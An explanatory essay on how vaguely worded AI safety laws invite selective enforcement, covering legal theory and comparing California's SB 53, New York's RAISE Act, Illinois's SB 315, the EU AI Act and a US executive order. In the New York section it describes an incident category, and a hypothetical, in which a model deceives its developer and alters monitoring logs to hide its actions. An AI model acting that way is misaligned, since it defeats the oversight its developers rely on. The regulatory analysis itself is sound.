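# Vaguely Worded AI Safety Rules and the Risk of Selective Enforcement

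## What vague rules and selective enforcement are

AI safety rules are the laws, regulations and official orders that governments use to try to prevent artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. Many of them use open-ended terms such as "reasonable", "material risk" or "unacceptable risk". Suppose a law requires companies that train large AI models to take reasonable care against catastrophic misuse. A company tests its model for three months, fixes the faults it finds, writes up the results and puts the model on sale. It still does not know whether it has obeyed the law, because an official at the enforcing agency could read the same write-up and defend either the conclusion that three months of testing was enough or the conclusion that a careful developer would have tested for six.

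Most officials in that position presumably try to get the answer right, and a vague law may let them act on dangers that nobody foresaw when it passed. But it also helps an official who has a grudge against the company, perhaps because its executives criticised the government. That official can call three months too short for this company and leave alone a competitor with an identical test record. Lawyers call this selective enforcement, which means acting against one party but not against others who are alike in every respect relevant to the law's purpose. Retaliation often accompanies selective enforcement, but it means acting against a party because of its protected speech or petitioning, whether or not the official spares anyone else.

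The words "alike in every respect relevant to the law's purpose" matter because two companies can do the same thing and still differ in ways that justify treating them differently. If both cut their testing short, but one has a hundred times as many users or a string of past accidents, a safety agency has good reason to investigate that one first. Investigating one company and not another is therefore not improper in itself.

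### Rules, standards and open texture

In the narrow sense, a rule is a legal command whose content lawmakers fix before anyone acts, such as a numerical threshold. A standard is a command whose content is settled only when someone applies it to a case, such as a duty of "reasonable care". *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026), an article on regulating new technology, distinguishes the two with a test from 1950s legal theory. An official applying a rule needs only to establish the facts, while an official applying a standard must also judge the quality of what happened. The economist and lawyer Louis Kaplow, whom Dickinson cites, argued that rules cost more to write because somebody must work out the content in advance, while standards cost more for legal advisers to predict and for enforcers to apply.

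Montana had a vague speed rule in the 1990s. Instead of setting a numerical daytime limit for cars, state law told drivers to go no faster than was "reasonable and proper under the conditions". In March 1996 a highway patrolman ticketed Rudy Stanko after following his nearly new Camaro for about eight miles at a steady 85 miles an hour, on a dry road with hardly any traffic. The patrolman pointed to hills, curves and a narrow road without shoulders, but offered no opinion on what speed would have been reasonable. In *State of Montana v. Rudy Stanko* (1998), the Montana Supreme Court asked the state's Attorney General for a speed at which a driver with a sound car on a clear, dry, empty road could be sure of obeying the law, and he could not give one. About 190 officers were on the road, and each used individual judgement because they had no specific guidelines. When one judge suggested that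 a driver just doesn't know, the Attorney General agreed, "You don't know," but added that the statute offered plenty of guidance.

The text did list factors to take into account, among them traffic, brakes, the weight of the vehicle, the slope and width of the road and the view ahead. But as the Montana Supreme Court observed, it gave drivers and officers no way to weigh these factors against one another. Drafters of AI laws also tend to use lists of factors. A company can learn from such a list what to consider, but not when it has done enough, unless the list comes with weights or decided examples.

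The court struck down the speed provision by four votes to three, according to Trucknews' *Montana looks for a quick solution on speed limits*, and the Attorney General asked the legislature for numerical limits. The later law, the Montana Legislature's *61-8-303. Speed restrictions*, combines a rule with a standard. On ordinary highways it sets a limit of 70 miles an hour by day and 65 by night, but it still requires drivers under that limit to go no faster than is "reasonable and prudent", so a driver doing 60 on ice can get a ticket. Plenty of regulation mixes the two in this way, so the label "rule" or "standard" often describes only one clause of a law.

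Even a carefully drafted rule leaves some cases open. The British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart called this feature of general words open texture. According to *Friedrich Waismann's Open Texture Argument* (2023), Hart's 1961 work on law took the term from a 1945 paper by the philosopher Waismann, who was writing about why we can never conclusively verify most statements that use empirical concepts. Hart's legal version, as Bix (1991) sets it out, starts from the idea that legal rules characteristically have a core of plain meaning. "No vehicles in the park" plainly keeps out a family car, but the word "vehicle" does not settle whether the rule keeps out an electric scooter, or a truck that a veterans' group wants to mount on a plinth as a memorial.

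English courts faced such a case in *Garner v Burr* (1951), which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Law and Language* discusses. Lawrence Burr had fitted iron wheels to a chicken coop and towed it down the road behind a tractor. The law made it an offence to use a "vehicle" on a road without pneumatic tyres. The magistrates acquitted Burr, apparently because they did not consider a chicken coop a vehicle. The appeal court disagreed, reasoning that Parliament wanted to protect road surfaces and that iron wheels damage them whatever they carry. Both courts knew English well and seem to have been trying to apply the Act in good faith, but they gave different weight to two respectable principles: that courts should serve a statute's purpose, and that nobody should be punished for conduct the statute did not clearly forbid.

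A numerical threshold can become unclear in the same way. Suppose a safety law covers every model trained with more than a stated amount of computation, and a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a much larger one. The threshold is exact, but whether the larger model's computation counts toward it depends on what "training" means in a case the drafters may not have considered. Precise drafting makes such gaps rarer but cannot rule them out.

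Legal philosophers have long disagreed about what an official does when a rule's wording doesn't settle a case. Hart held that the law then leaves the official a real choice. Ronald Dworkin, his best-known critic, held that there is virtually always a right answer, however hard it is to find. If Dworkin is right, an official who rules against a disliked company on the weaker reading has got the law wrong. On Hart's view, the official may have made no legal mistake, and the company can only object to the motive. In practice the company is not much better off either way, since an outsider cannot infer the motive from a decision that the wording allows.

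### Vagueness, ambiguity, breadth and discretion

Vagueness is uncertainty about which conduct a provision covers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates it with bald tyres. A new tyre is not bald, and if losing one molecule of rubber never makes a tyre bald, then no tyre ever goes bald, however much it wears. That conclusion is absurd, but nobody can identify the molecule whose loss makes a tyre bald. "Adequate testing" is vague in the same way, because nobody can identify the day of testing that makes it adequate.

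Ambiguity is a different fault. An ambiguous provision has two or more distinct meanings, each of which may be fairly clear, and a definition can cure it by choosing one. He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, give the instruction "minimize harm", which a reader can take to mean physical harm only or to include emotional and reputational harm. Once a drafter has picked the physical meaning the ambiguity has gone. The vagueness has not, because nobody has yet decided how much physical harm is too much. (He and colleagues themselves use "interpretive ambiguity" for both problems.)

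Breadth is how much conduct a law covers, and a law can be broad without being vague. The American anti-hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, penalises people who exceed their "authorized access" to a computer. The US government read this to cover anyone who used a computer for a purpose the owner's policy forbade. On that reading, an employee who checked a private email account on an office machine, against company policy, had broken federal law. The rule is clear, but it covers a vast number of people, and Dickinson argues that it let enforcers use the statute against anyone they disfavoured. The Supreme Court rejected the government's reading in 2021, in *Van Buren v. United States*. Critics had called the statute vague as well as broad, and lower courts had disagreed about its meaning for years, so a law can have both faults.

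Enforcement discretion is an official's freedom to choose whether, when and against whom to act. Every agency has some, because none has the staff to pursue every violation. Dickinson concludes that enforcement is "necessarily selective", but in a weaker sense than the one defined above, meaning that an agency must choose which violations to pursue and may do so on good grounds.

Precise rules can also be enforced selectively, as two cases show. The national speed limit of 55 miles an hour, which Congress repealed in 1995, was about as precise as a law can be. The columnist Jacoby's *Speed didn't kill* quotes Stephen Moore of the Cato Institute, who called it "arguably the most disobeyed federal law in American history". Both writers were hostile to the limit, and Moore's claim is hedged, but where nearly every driver is speeding, a patrolman can stop nearly any of them, however precise the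 limit is. Dickinson cites a federal case, *United States v. Foreste*, in which an officer testified to setting out to find a traffic violation by one particular vehicle, and to finding one. Robert Jackson, later a Supreme Court justice, warned of this danger when he said that a prosecutor "will pick people he thinks he should get" and then look for an offence.

For the opposite case, imagine a board whose members serve fixed terms that no minister can cut short. The law requires the board to investigate every serious accident at every AI company, decide each time whether the company took reasonable care, and publish its reasons. "Reasonable care" is vague, and in the early years companies will complain, rightly, that they cannot predict the board's decisions. But the board cannot choose its targets, so its errors fall on the government's friends and critics alike. The standard should also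 become less vague over time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that precedent and settled practice can make the legal effect of a phrase more exact than its ordinary meaning, so a company that has read thirty of the board's decisions knows more about what counts as reasonable care than it could learn from the statute alone.

Such a board might still treat like cases differently by accident. He and colleagues had a panel of language models, standing in for reasonable interpreters, judge whether conduct complied with written principles in 5,000 scenarios from a collection of real chatbot conversations. The models disagreed, but significantly less after the researchers rewrote the unclear principles or told them which method of interpretation to follow. AI judges are an imperfect guide to human officials, but the experiment shows that vague wording produces inconsistent results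 even among judges who have no stake in the outcome, which is hard to see in a courtroom. Stanko's ticket may well have been an example. Another of the 190 officers might have let the Camaro go, and the court's account gives no sign that the one who stopped it had anything against the driver.

So who applies a rule matters at least as much as how it is worded. Dickinson's own position depends on this. The article warns against giving agencies new discretionary powers over AI, yet it recommends leaving AI to broad old doctrines such as negligence, which are themselves standards. These positions fit together if judges developing the common law are harder to turn against a particular company than agency staff are. Relying on a broad standard makes less sense where an agency both applies it and employs the people who hear the appeal. Dickinson, citing the legal scholar Kent Barnett, reports that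 such adjudicators can lean towards the agency's priorities.

### An attempt to measure discretion

Legal scholars have long argued about enforcement discretion without measuring it across a whole body of law. In *Freeing the Law with LOCUS*, Peskoff, Barrow and colleagues (2026) tried to measure it in American local ordinances, the city and county laws on matters like zoning, noise and business licences. They collected the codes of 9,239 cities and counties and released a public version with about 2.2 million provisions, each scored for enforcement discretion.

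By their definition, a law leaves more discretion the more that officials' decisions, and not people's own behaviour, determine who faces enforcement. To score high, a law needs both breadth of exposure and textual latitude. Breadth of exposure means that many people could be targets, either because the conditions that trigger the law are vague or evaluative or because people meet those conditions all the time. Textual latitude means that the wording leaves officials free to decide whether, when, against whom and how to act. Neither is enough alone. If a law exposes everybody but requires uniform enforcement, officials have little to choose. A law that gives officials sweeping freedom over the city's internal paperwork does not expose private citizens to enforcement.

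This definition gives the right results in both test cases. The 55-mile limit scores high because most drivers exceeded it and officers chose among them, while the imaginary accident board scores low because the law requires it to take every case. The definition also correctly treats vagueness as one of several ways a law can expose many people.

To score the ordinances, the researchers drew a sample of 10,000 and had GPT-5.4-nano, a small OpenAI model, make 200,000 pairwise comparisons, each time picking the ordinance that left more to officials' discretion. They had the model compare every pair in both orders, because order can sway such judgements. A rating system like those used to rank players by wins and losses then turned the results into a score for each ordinance. The researchers trained a second, cheaper model to predict these scores from the text and ran it on the whole collection.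 They did the same for three other qualities: opacity (how hard it is for an ordinary person to know what the law requires), paternalism, and how urgently the text presents the problem. On ordinances held back from training, the predictions correlated with the original ratings at between 0.82 and 0.94.

Those correlations show that the cheap model learned to imitate the first one, not that a lawyer would agree with either. The published scores, in LocalLaws' public dataset *LOCUS v1*, run from −2.5 to 3.35, with zero roughly average, and they look sensible at the extremes. In King Cove, Alaska, the description of the city seal gets −1.65, the general penalty clause 0.25, and the clause that lets the city sue violators and seek injunctions 1.09. But single scores should be treated with caution. A list of definitions for city officials' conflicts of interest gets 0.96, almost as high as the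 injunction clause, although it concerns the city's own officials and should be near the bottom under the researchers' definition.

Peskoff and colleagues concentrate on opacity and paternalism. They find that county codes are more opaque than city codes on average, that Florida's local law is more than twice as opaque as any other state's, and that opacity and paternalism are nearly unrelated (a correlation of 0.11). They do not report where discretion is highest, or whether the laws that are hardest to understand also leave the most to officials, so for now LOCUS offers the debate over AI rules only a good definition of discretion. Anyone could calculate the correlation between opacity and discretion, since the dataset has both scores for every provision. The result would need careful reading, because vague triggers count towards discretion and undefined terms count towards opacity, so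 some correlation would appear by construction.

### What vagueness does to a biased official's power

An invented example shows how vagueness and bias work together. Suppose two AI companies are equally careful. Officials like one of them and dislike the other. Each faces a fine of $10 million if an investigation ends in a finding of breach, and its expected penalty is:

expected penalty = chance of an investigation × chance that it ends in a finding against a careful firm × fine

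Suppose officials have a 5% chance of investigating the favoured firm and an 80% chance of investigating the disfavoured one. An investigation wrongly finds a careful firm in violation 2% of the time under a clear rule, and 40% of the time under a vague rule that leaves the meaning of "careful" in dispute.

| | Favoured firm (5%) | Disfavoured firm (80%) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear rule (2% wrongful findings) | $10,000 | $160,000 | $150,000 |
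| Vague rule (40% wrongful findings) | $200,000 | $3.2 million | $3 million |

The disfavoured firm's expected penalty is 16 times the favoured firm's under either wording, because the ratio depends only on how officials choose whom to investigate. But the difference in dollars grows twentyfold, from $150,000 to $3 million. The disfavoured firm would gain roughly that much by getting back into favour, so it may drop a lawsuit or keep quiet about a policy it opposes without an official ever imposing the fine.

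If officials investigate both firms at the same rate, the gap in expected penalties disappears, though the vague rule is still expensive for everyone. If the rule is precise but no firm can keep it, like the 55-mile limit, every investigation ends in a finding, and the gap rises to $7.5 million. The benefit of a clear rule therefore depends on careful firms being able to comply. If the same officials open and decide cases, bias can affect both decisions. If they find against the favoured firm in 10% of investigations and against the disfavoured one in 60%, the expected penalties become $50,000 and $4.8 million, so the disfavoured firm's is 96 times as large.

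The example favors clear rules in one respect, because both firms in it are careful. It leaves out the careless firm that stays just within a numerical limit, which only a standard would catch. It also leaves out the cost of the investigation, which a company pays even when it wins.

### The worry in four premises

Set out as an argument, the worry about vague AI safety rules has four premises:

1. AI safety rules are vague.
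2. Vagueness widens the choice of targets.
3. Some officials will choose on improper grounds.
4. Courts and other checks will not reliably stop them.

In the worked example, the first two premises concern the rise from 2% to 40%, the third the difference between 5% and 80%, and the fourth whether a wrongful fine survives a challenge. A government can accept one premise and deny another. It might concede that "reasonable care" is vague but answer that an independent board applies it, or concede that officials are sometimes biased but answer that judges throw out such cases.

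The third premise is plausible in general but hard to prove in a particular case. Dickinson gives an example from each side of American politics: the tax authority's scrutiny of conservative Tea Party groups under President Obama, and the Department of Education's investigations of Harvard, Yale and Columbia under President Trump, which critics called politically motivated. But Dickinson also cites later reporting that the tax authority had scrutinized groups across party lines, and a legal scholar's review that concluded it had followed appropriate procedures. Apparent bias can turn out to be a clumsy method of sorting cases, and officials who are biased have good reason to disguise their bias as such a method. The later sections test each premise, beginning with the wording of the laws.

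## Open-ended wording in current AI safety laws

Some provisions in AI safety rules are vague and others are not, often within the same law. California, New York and Illinois have passed safety laws for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. The European Union regulates the same companies through its AI Act, and the US federal government has set up a voluntary review by executive order. All of these texts use words like "material", "reasonable" or "appropriate". An official's reading of such a word decides whether a company pays a fine under some provisions, but only affects what the company has to write about under others.

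Some of these laws have not taken effect yet. California's SB 53 has applied since January 1, 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 and amended in March 2026, takes effect on January 1, 2027. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect the same day, but developers have until January 1, 2028 to publish safety plans and hire auditors. The EU's duties have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine companies for breaching them since August 2, 2026. The state laws may not last in their present form. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) reports that a bipartisan federal discussion draft of June 2026 would temporarily override certain state AI laws.

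### Thresholds and deadlines

The three state laws use the same main numbers. A frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including later fine-tuning. A "large" frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. The laws aim to prevent any single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes the coverage thresholds as materially identical.

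An official with a grudge has little room to interpret these numbers selectively, since a company's revenue can be checked against the $500 million threshold. Frontier developers below this threshold must still publish basic reports on their models, report serious incidents and avoid misleading statements, but the main penalty clauses in all three states name only developers above it.

The compute threshold has the gap described earlier, where a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a much larger one, a method called knowledge distillation. The state laws count compute from the original training run and from "material modifications" to a preceding model, but a new model trained from scratch on another's outputs is not obviously a modification of anything. An early print of the RAISE Act, on the New York State Senate's website, expressly covered models made by distillation, but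 the final text omits that provision.

Thresholds also go out of date, and the states handle that differently. By January 1, 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions. It must consider whether developers could tell before training a model that the law would cover them. Only the legislature can adopt the updates, so no official can change a definition to cover one particular company.

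### California: the company writes the benchmark

SB 53 (full text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's activities will "materially contribute" to harm on the scale above. The harm must result from the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user.

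The definition sets a numerical threshold for the size of the harm but not for its likelihood. Suppose a company's testers estimate a 1 in 10,000 chance each year that someone will use its model to kill more than 50 people with a pathogen. Two officials could disagree about whether that risk is "material" without either misreading the text. They could also disagree about whether a danger was foreseeable if the company's testers missed it but a better team would have found it.

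SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", a safety plan covering ten topics. These include how the company decides that a model has dangerous capabilities, what safeguards it then applies, how it uses outside assessors and how it protects unreleased models from theft. The Attorney General can seek a penalty when a large developer fails to publish or send a required document, makes a materially false or misleading statement, fails to report an incident, or breaks its own plan. The law does not punish companies for creating catastrophic risks, a standard that would leave a great deal to the enforcer's judgment. The legislature's findings mention developers "taking due care", but no operative section turns that phrase into a duty.

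The company in the earlier example tested its model for three months and could not tell whether that was enough. Under SB 53, the answer depends mainly on what it had promised. If its plan promised 90 days of testing and it stopped after 60, the Attorney General only has to prove the dates. If the plan promised "adequate" testing, the standard is still vague, although the company chose the word. If the plan promised no particular length, an official who believes that careful developers test for six months has no obvious case. Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* notes that neither law requires specific tests, which leaves open how much testing compliance takes.

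This arrangement protects companies from an official's shifting opinion, but it rewards vague promises, because a careful company that makes exact ones is easier to catch breaking them than a careless company that makes loose ones. A company may also weaken its plan, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The Attorney General could argue that an evasive plan is not a "compliant document", and the statute does not settle how detailed a plan must be. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a study of how to implement the law, lists the level of detail among the choices California makes at the start of implementation. Until the state makes that choice, an enforcer has some room to accept one company's thin plan and reject another's.

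The clause on misleading statements is more open-ended. No frontier developer may make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk, and a large developer may not make one about its compliance with its plan. The clause is not limited to official filings, so it appears to cover blog posts and executives' interviews. It exempts a statement that was "made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances". Both conditions must be met, so a sincere company still loses if a court finds that its belief was unreasonable. Executives of AI companies often talk about risk, which would give a hostile official many statements to choose from. But a state that relies on companies' own accounts of their safety needs some remedy when those accounts are false, and a law can't list every misleading statement in advance.

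California's Office of Emergency Services receives the incident reports, but only the Attorney General can sue. Penalties depend on severity and are capped at $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue. The Act does not define how to count violations, so a month of missed security checks might count as one violation or thirty. The Attorney General must persuade a court, and a company that loses can appeal. Under Section 5, judges must construe the Act liberally to achieve its purposes, which favours the state in doubtful cases.

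Although courts can correct an unjustified lawsuit, nobody can easily correct the Attorney General's decision not to sue. Rival companies and injured people cannot enforce the Act themselves. Incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law, and the annual public summary must be anonymised, so a company facing a penalty may find it hard to learn whether a competitor did the same thing and escaped. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a paper by Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that wants stronger rules, argues that enforcement will rest on media reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. The group objects that violations will go unnoticed, but relying on suspicion also makes it hard to choose targets evenly.

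### New York: a short deadline and a rulemaking office

New York copied most of California's definitions and its requirement that developers follow their published plans. In New York, the plan must describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" the ten topics, while California requires it to describe how the developer "approaches" them. Gluck thinks the change of verb may not matter, or may modestly signal that New York expects more evidence of what developers do in practice.

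Incident reporting rules differ more. California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident after discovering it. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which contains the final text of the RAISE Act, gives them 72 hours after they either determine that an incident has occurred or learn facts "sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that one has. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, both states require developers to report it to an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

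Most kinds of critical safety incident involve actual death, injury or other serious harm, which is easy to recognize. The fourth kind, which requires no injury, covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke the deception, in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk".

A company's engineers might notice on Monday morning that a model has altered the logs they use to monitor it, which could be a software fault. If they conclude on Friday that the model was hiding its actions and that the danger is serious, and file a report that afternoon, they are well within California's 15-day deadline on any reading. New York allows 72 hours, and its Attorney General could argue that Monday's facts already supported a reasonable belief, so the deadline passed on Thursday morning. The company could reply that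 the clock started with its determination on Friday. New York's law joins the two starting points with "or" and has no rule for when they differ, so it is ambiguous as well as vague. Illinois also allows 72 hours but counts only from the reasonable belief, which removes the ambiguity, though "reasonable belief" is still vague.

The objective test sensibly prevents a company from avoiding its duty to report by never reaching a conclusion. But it also makes the 72-hour deadline less precise than it looks, because it can be unclear when the clock started, and this uncertainty matters more when the deadline is short.

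New York also created an office within its Department of Financial Services that can write regulations. The office reports to the department's superintendent, whom the governor appoints. It could clarify the law, for instance by publishing examples of facts that do and do not support a reasonable belief. But it may also consider additional reporting or publication requirements where it decides that they would promote safety and transparency, a purpose broad enough to cover nearly any request. Regulations are poorly suited to punishing a single developer, though, because they apply to every developer.

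The Attorney General brings the main cases in court and can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. The office itself can fine a company $1,000 a day, after notice and a hearing, for filing false information or failing to file a disclosure statement about its ownership and contacts. A large developer may not develop or operate a frontier model in the state without a current statement. That is a severe sanction in principle, but the Act does not expressly allow the office to refuse a complete filing.

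### Illinois: an outside auditor

Illinois's law follows the same template and sets the same maximum penalties as New York's, and only the state's Attorney General can sue. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* records votes of 52 to 5 for the bill in the Senate and 110 to 0 in the House. The law's main addition is that each large developer must pay an independent third party to audit its compliance every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*).

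The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* sets both exact and loosely worded conditions for audits. The auditor and developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. The auditor must have "demonstrated competence" and follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", although few such practices exist for frontier AI. The audit report must state whether the developer has "substantially complied" and describe any "material deviations". Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a redacted copy and send one to the Attorney General.

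These terms are as vague as any in California's law, but an auditor chosen by the company applies them first. A company violates the law if it fails to have an audit, but not merely because the audit is unfavourable. The Attorney General can sue a company that its auditor has cleared, though doing so would be awkward. Because every large developer will have a published report, outsiders will be able to see if the Attorney General sues one company and ignores another whose auditor found the same fault, unless redactions hide the finding.

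The main weakness of audits is the supply of qualified auditors. Latham & Watkins expects few firms to qualify at first, because financial auditors may not know AI safety and AI safety researchers may never have conducted an audit. Similar doubts seem to have shaped California's SB 53. According to a California State Assembly analysis, an earlier version of the bill required annual audits but delayed them until 2030 to give the new auditing industry time to grow. The enacted law does not require audits.

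### The "unreasonable risk" duty that lawmakers dropped

California and New York both nearly enacted a different kind of law. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) recounts that the California legislature passed SB 1047, the stricter predecessor of SB 53, in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. SB 1047 would have required developers to take reasonable care and forbidden them to release a covered model if there was an "unreasonable risk" that it would cause or materially enable critical harm. The bill listed considerations for judging reasonable care, including how a developer's safety protocol compared with those of companies with similarly powerful models, but like Montana's list of driving conditions, it gave them no weights. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could have reached 10%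 of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and 30% for later violations.

New York's original RAISE bill used similarly open-ended wording. An early version forbade a large developer to deploy a model if doing so "would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". According to the National Law Review, the version the legislature passed in 2025 still required "appropriate safeguards to prevent unreasonable risk". The law firm Willkie (2025) put the maximum penalties at $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, ten times the maximums New York finally enacted.

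Under such a law, the company that tested for three months can follow its own plan fully and still lose, because an official, and later a judge, decides how much risk is too much. The duty's advantage over California's present approach is that a developer who wrote a weak plan and followed it could still be liable for a reckless release. But the enforcer now sets the standard, and might not choose one until it is already considering a particular company.

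New York Governor Hochul objected partly to the wording of the state's AI safety bill. In a memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she wrote that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity". MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* (2026) reports that Hochul had threatened to veto the bill or replace its whole text with California's, and that the sponsor, Alex Bores, negotiated a compromise that kept several of the bill's provisions.

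When negotiators removed the vaguest duty from New York's bill as part of the compromise, they also removed the provision that did most to make companies' safety plans precise. The early print required each safety protocol to set out its requirements in enough detail for a third party to "readily ascertain" whether the company had followed them. That would have made it harder for companies to write unenforceable plans. The final Act requires only a description "in detail".

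### The EU: open duties and a single enforcer

The European Union kept a duty closer to the one the states gave up. Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk" to test them with methods "reflecting the state of the art", "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level", report serious incidents "without undue delay", and ensure an "adequate level" of cybersecurity. The Act does not specify how far a provider must reduce a risk. Systemic risk includes reasonably foreseeable negative effects on public health, safety, fundamental rights or "society as a whole", which is much wider than the mass casualties and billion-dollar losses in the state laws.

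The Act presumes that a model has the relevant capabilities, and is therefore covered, if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. But the Commission has discretion on both sides of that line. It can designate a model below the line, using published criteria such as the number of users, and it decides whether to accept a provider's argument that a model above the line exceptionally poses no systemic risk.

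A Code of Practice, published in July 2025, supplies much of the missing detail. Independent experts drafted it after consulting companies, academics and civil society groups, and the Commission approved it as adequate. It turns "without undue delay" into deadlines of two to 15 days, depending on the harm. It names four risks that every signatory must examine: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It has each company define and justify its own criteria for the hardest point, how much risk is acceptable. So the EU also lets the company propose that benchmark, but the Commission can reject it.

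Signing the Code is voluntary. Companies that sign can rely on it to demonstrate compliance, while those that don't must show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance". In guidelines of July 2025, the Commission warned companies outside the Code to expect more requests for information, because it would know less about what they were doing. Meta refused to sign that month. The Commission's reason for treating such companies differently is legitimate, but it could also serve as an excuse if the Commission disliked one of them.

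Only the Commission can enforce these duties. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, order a company to reduce a risk, and restrict the model's availability on the European market or withdraw it. Fines run to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $100 billion in turnover, the maximum is $3 billion, a thousand times the highest penalty for a single violation under the New York or Illinois acts. The Commission can find a violation and set the fine itself, whereas an American state attorney general must first win in court. The company must then challenge the Commission's decision before the EU's courts, which can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. Having a single enforcer avoids 27 national interpretations of "adequate", but a company out of favour with the Commission has no other regulator to turn to.

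### The federal review: secret criteria and no formal penalty

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, creates no duty for developers. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave federal agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models and to set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's electronic intelligence service, decides which models qualify after consulting other officials.

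The order also told agencies to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under it, a developer can ask whether its model is covered, give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and work with the government to choose those partners. The order states that it does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

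Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others reviewed a draft of the framework in Washington on August 4, and that the White House had no plans to publish it. Only the select companies that might take part would know the details. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) called the framework one of the administration's most substantial efforts to create a formal review process for frontier AI models.

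The order contains no compute or revenue threshold, so the framework covers developers that choose to take part and whose models the NSA director designates. The Treasury, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA lead the work on the criteria, in consultation with the White House chief of staff, the Commerce Department and others. Companies helped shape the voluntary procedure, but the order gives them no role in setting the classified threshold. Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026) contrasts this secrecy with the EU's published criteria for classifying AI systems by risk.

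A secret threshold affects outsiders in much the same way as a vague one, even though it may be exact and the NSA may apply it to every model in the same way. A company that learns its model is covered, while a rival's is not, cannot check whether the two models scored differently. It also cannot appeal under the order, which creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government. Still, there are sensible reasons to classify a test of hacking ability, since publishing it could show attackers what the government worries about and let developers train their models to pass.

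The order attaches no penalty to a designation or to a refusal to take part, but either could have other consequences, so the lack of an appeal matters. Wilson Sonsini (2026), a law firm, notes that the clause against licensing does not mention export controls, and considers a covered model a strong candidate for them. A company might also hesitate to refuse a government that is an important customer. Being chosen as a trusted partner has some value too, because early access to a powerful model gives a firm a head start in finding and fixing its own weaknesses.

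### The provisions ranked

The table below ranks provisions by how much discretion each leaves to the enforcer, regardless of penalty size. The order of neighbouring rows is a matter of judgement.

| Provision | Left to the enforcer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Federal "covered frontier model" designation | Nearly everything | Classified threshold, one deciding official, no appeal under the order; but no direct penalty |
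| Ban on "unreasonable risk" (SB 1047 and original RAISE bill; never in force) | Very much | The enforcer supplies the benchmark, though a court must agree |
| EU duty to "assess and mitigate" systemic risks | Much | No stated level of acceptable risk; the Code of Practice and court review narrow the choice |
| New York's power to add reporting duties | Much | Broad purpose, but regulations apply to all developers |
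| State bans on misleading statements | A fair amount | "Materially" and "reasonable" are open, and companies make many statements |
| 72-hour incident reports (New York, Illinois) | Some | Exact period, uncertain starting point |
| State duty to follow one's own plan | Little to some | The company chooses the words, so it depends on how precisely it writes |
| Illinois's annual audit | Little | Whether an audit took place is a fact; the auditor's competence is open to dispute |
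| Compute and revenue thresholds in state laws | Almost nothing | Numbers, apart from unusual cases such as distillation |

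## Why lawmakers write AI safety rules loosely

Lawmakers may write "reasonable care" into an AI law because they don't yet know what a careful company ought to do. In *Trust but Verify*, Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and colleagues call the underlying problem an "evidence dilemma": AI changes so fast that a government that acts early may lock in measures that don't work, while one that waits leaves people exposed to serious risks. An open-ended duty lets the legislature act now and leave the duty's content to officials who will know more by the time a case comes up.

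### When a standard costs less than a rule

The economic version of this argument comes from Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*. Since rules cost more to write and standards cost more to apply, the choice depends largely on how often people will use the law. A legislature pays once to work out a speed limit, and millions of drivers then save themselves the trouble of working out a reasonable speed. For a situation that may come up twice in a decade, it is cheaper to wait and judge each case. A rule is the cheaper choice when:

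extra cost of writing the rule < number of uses × extra cost of applying a standard

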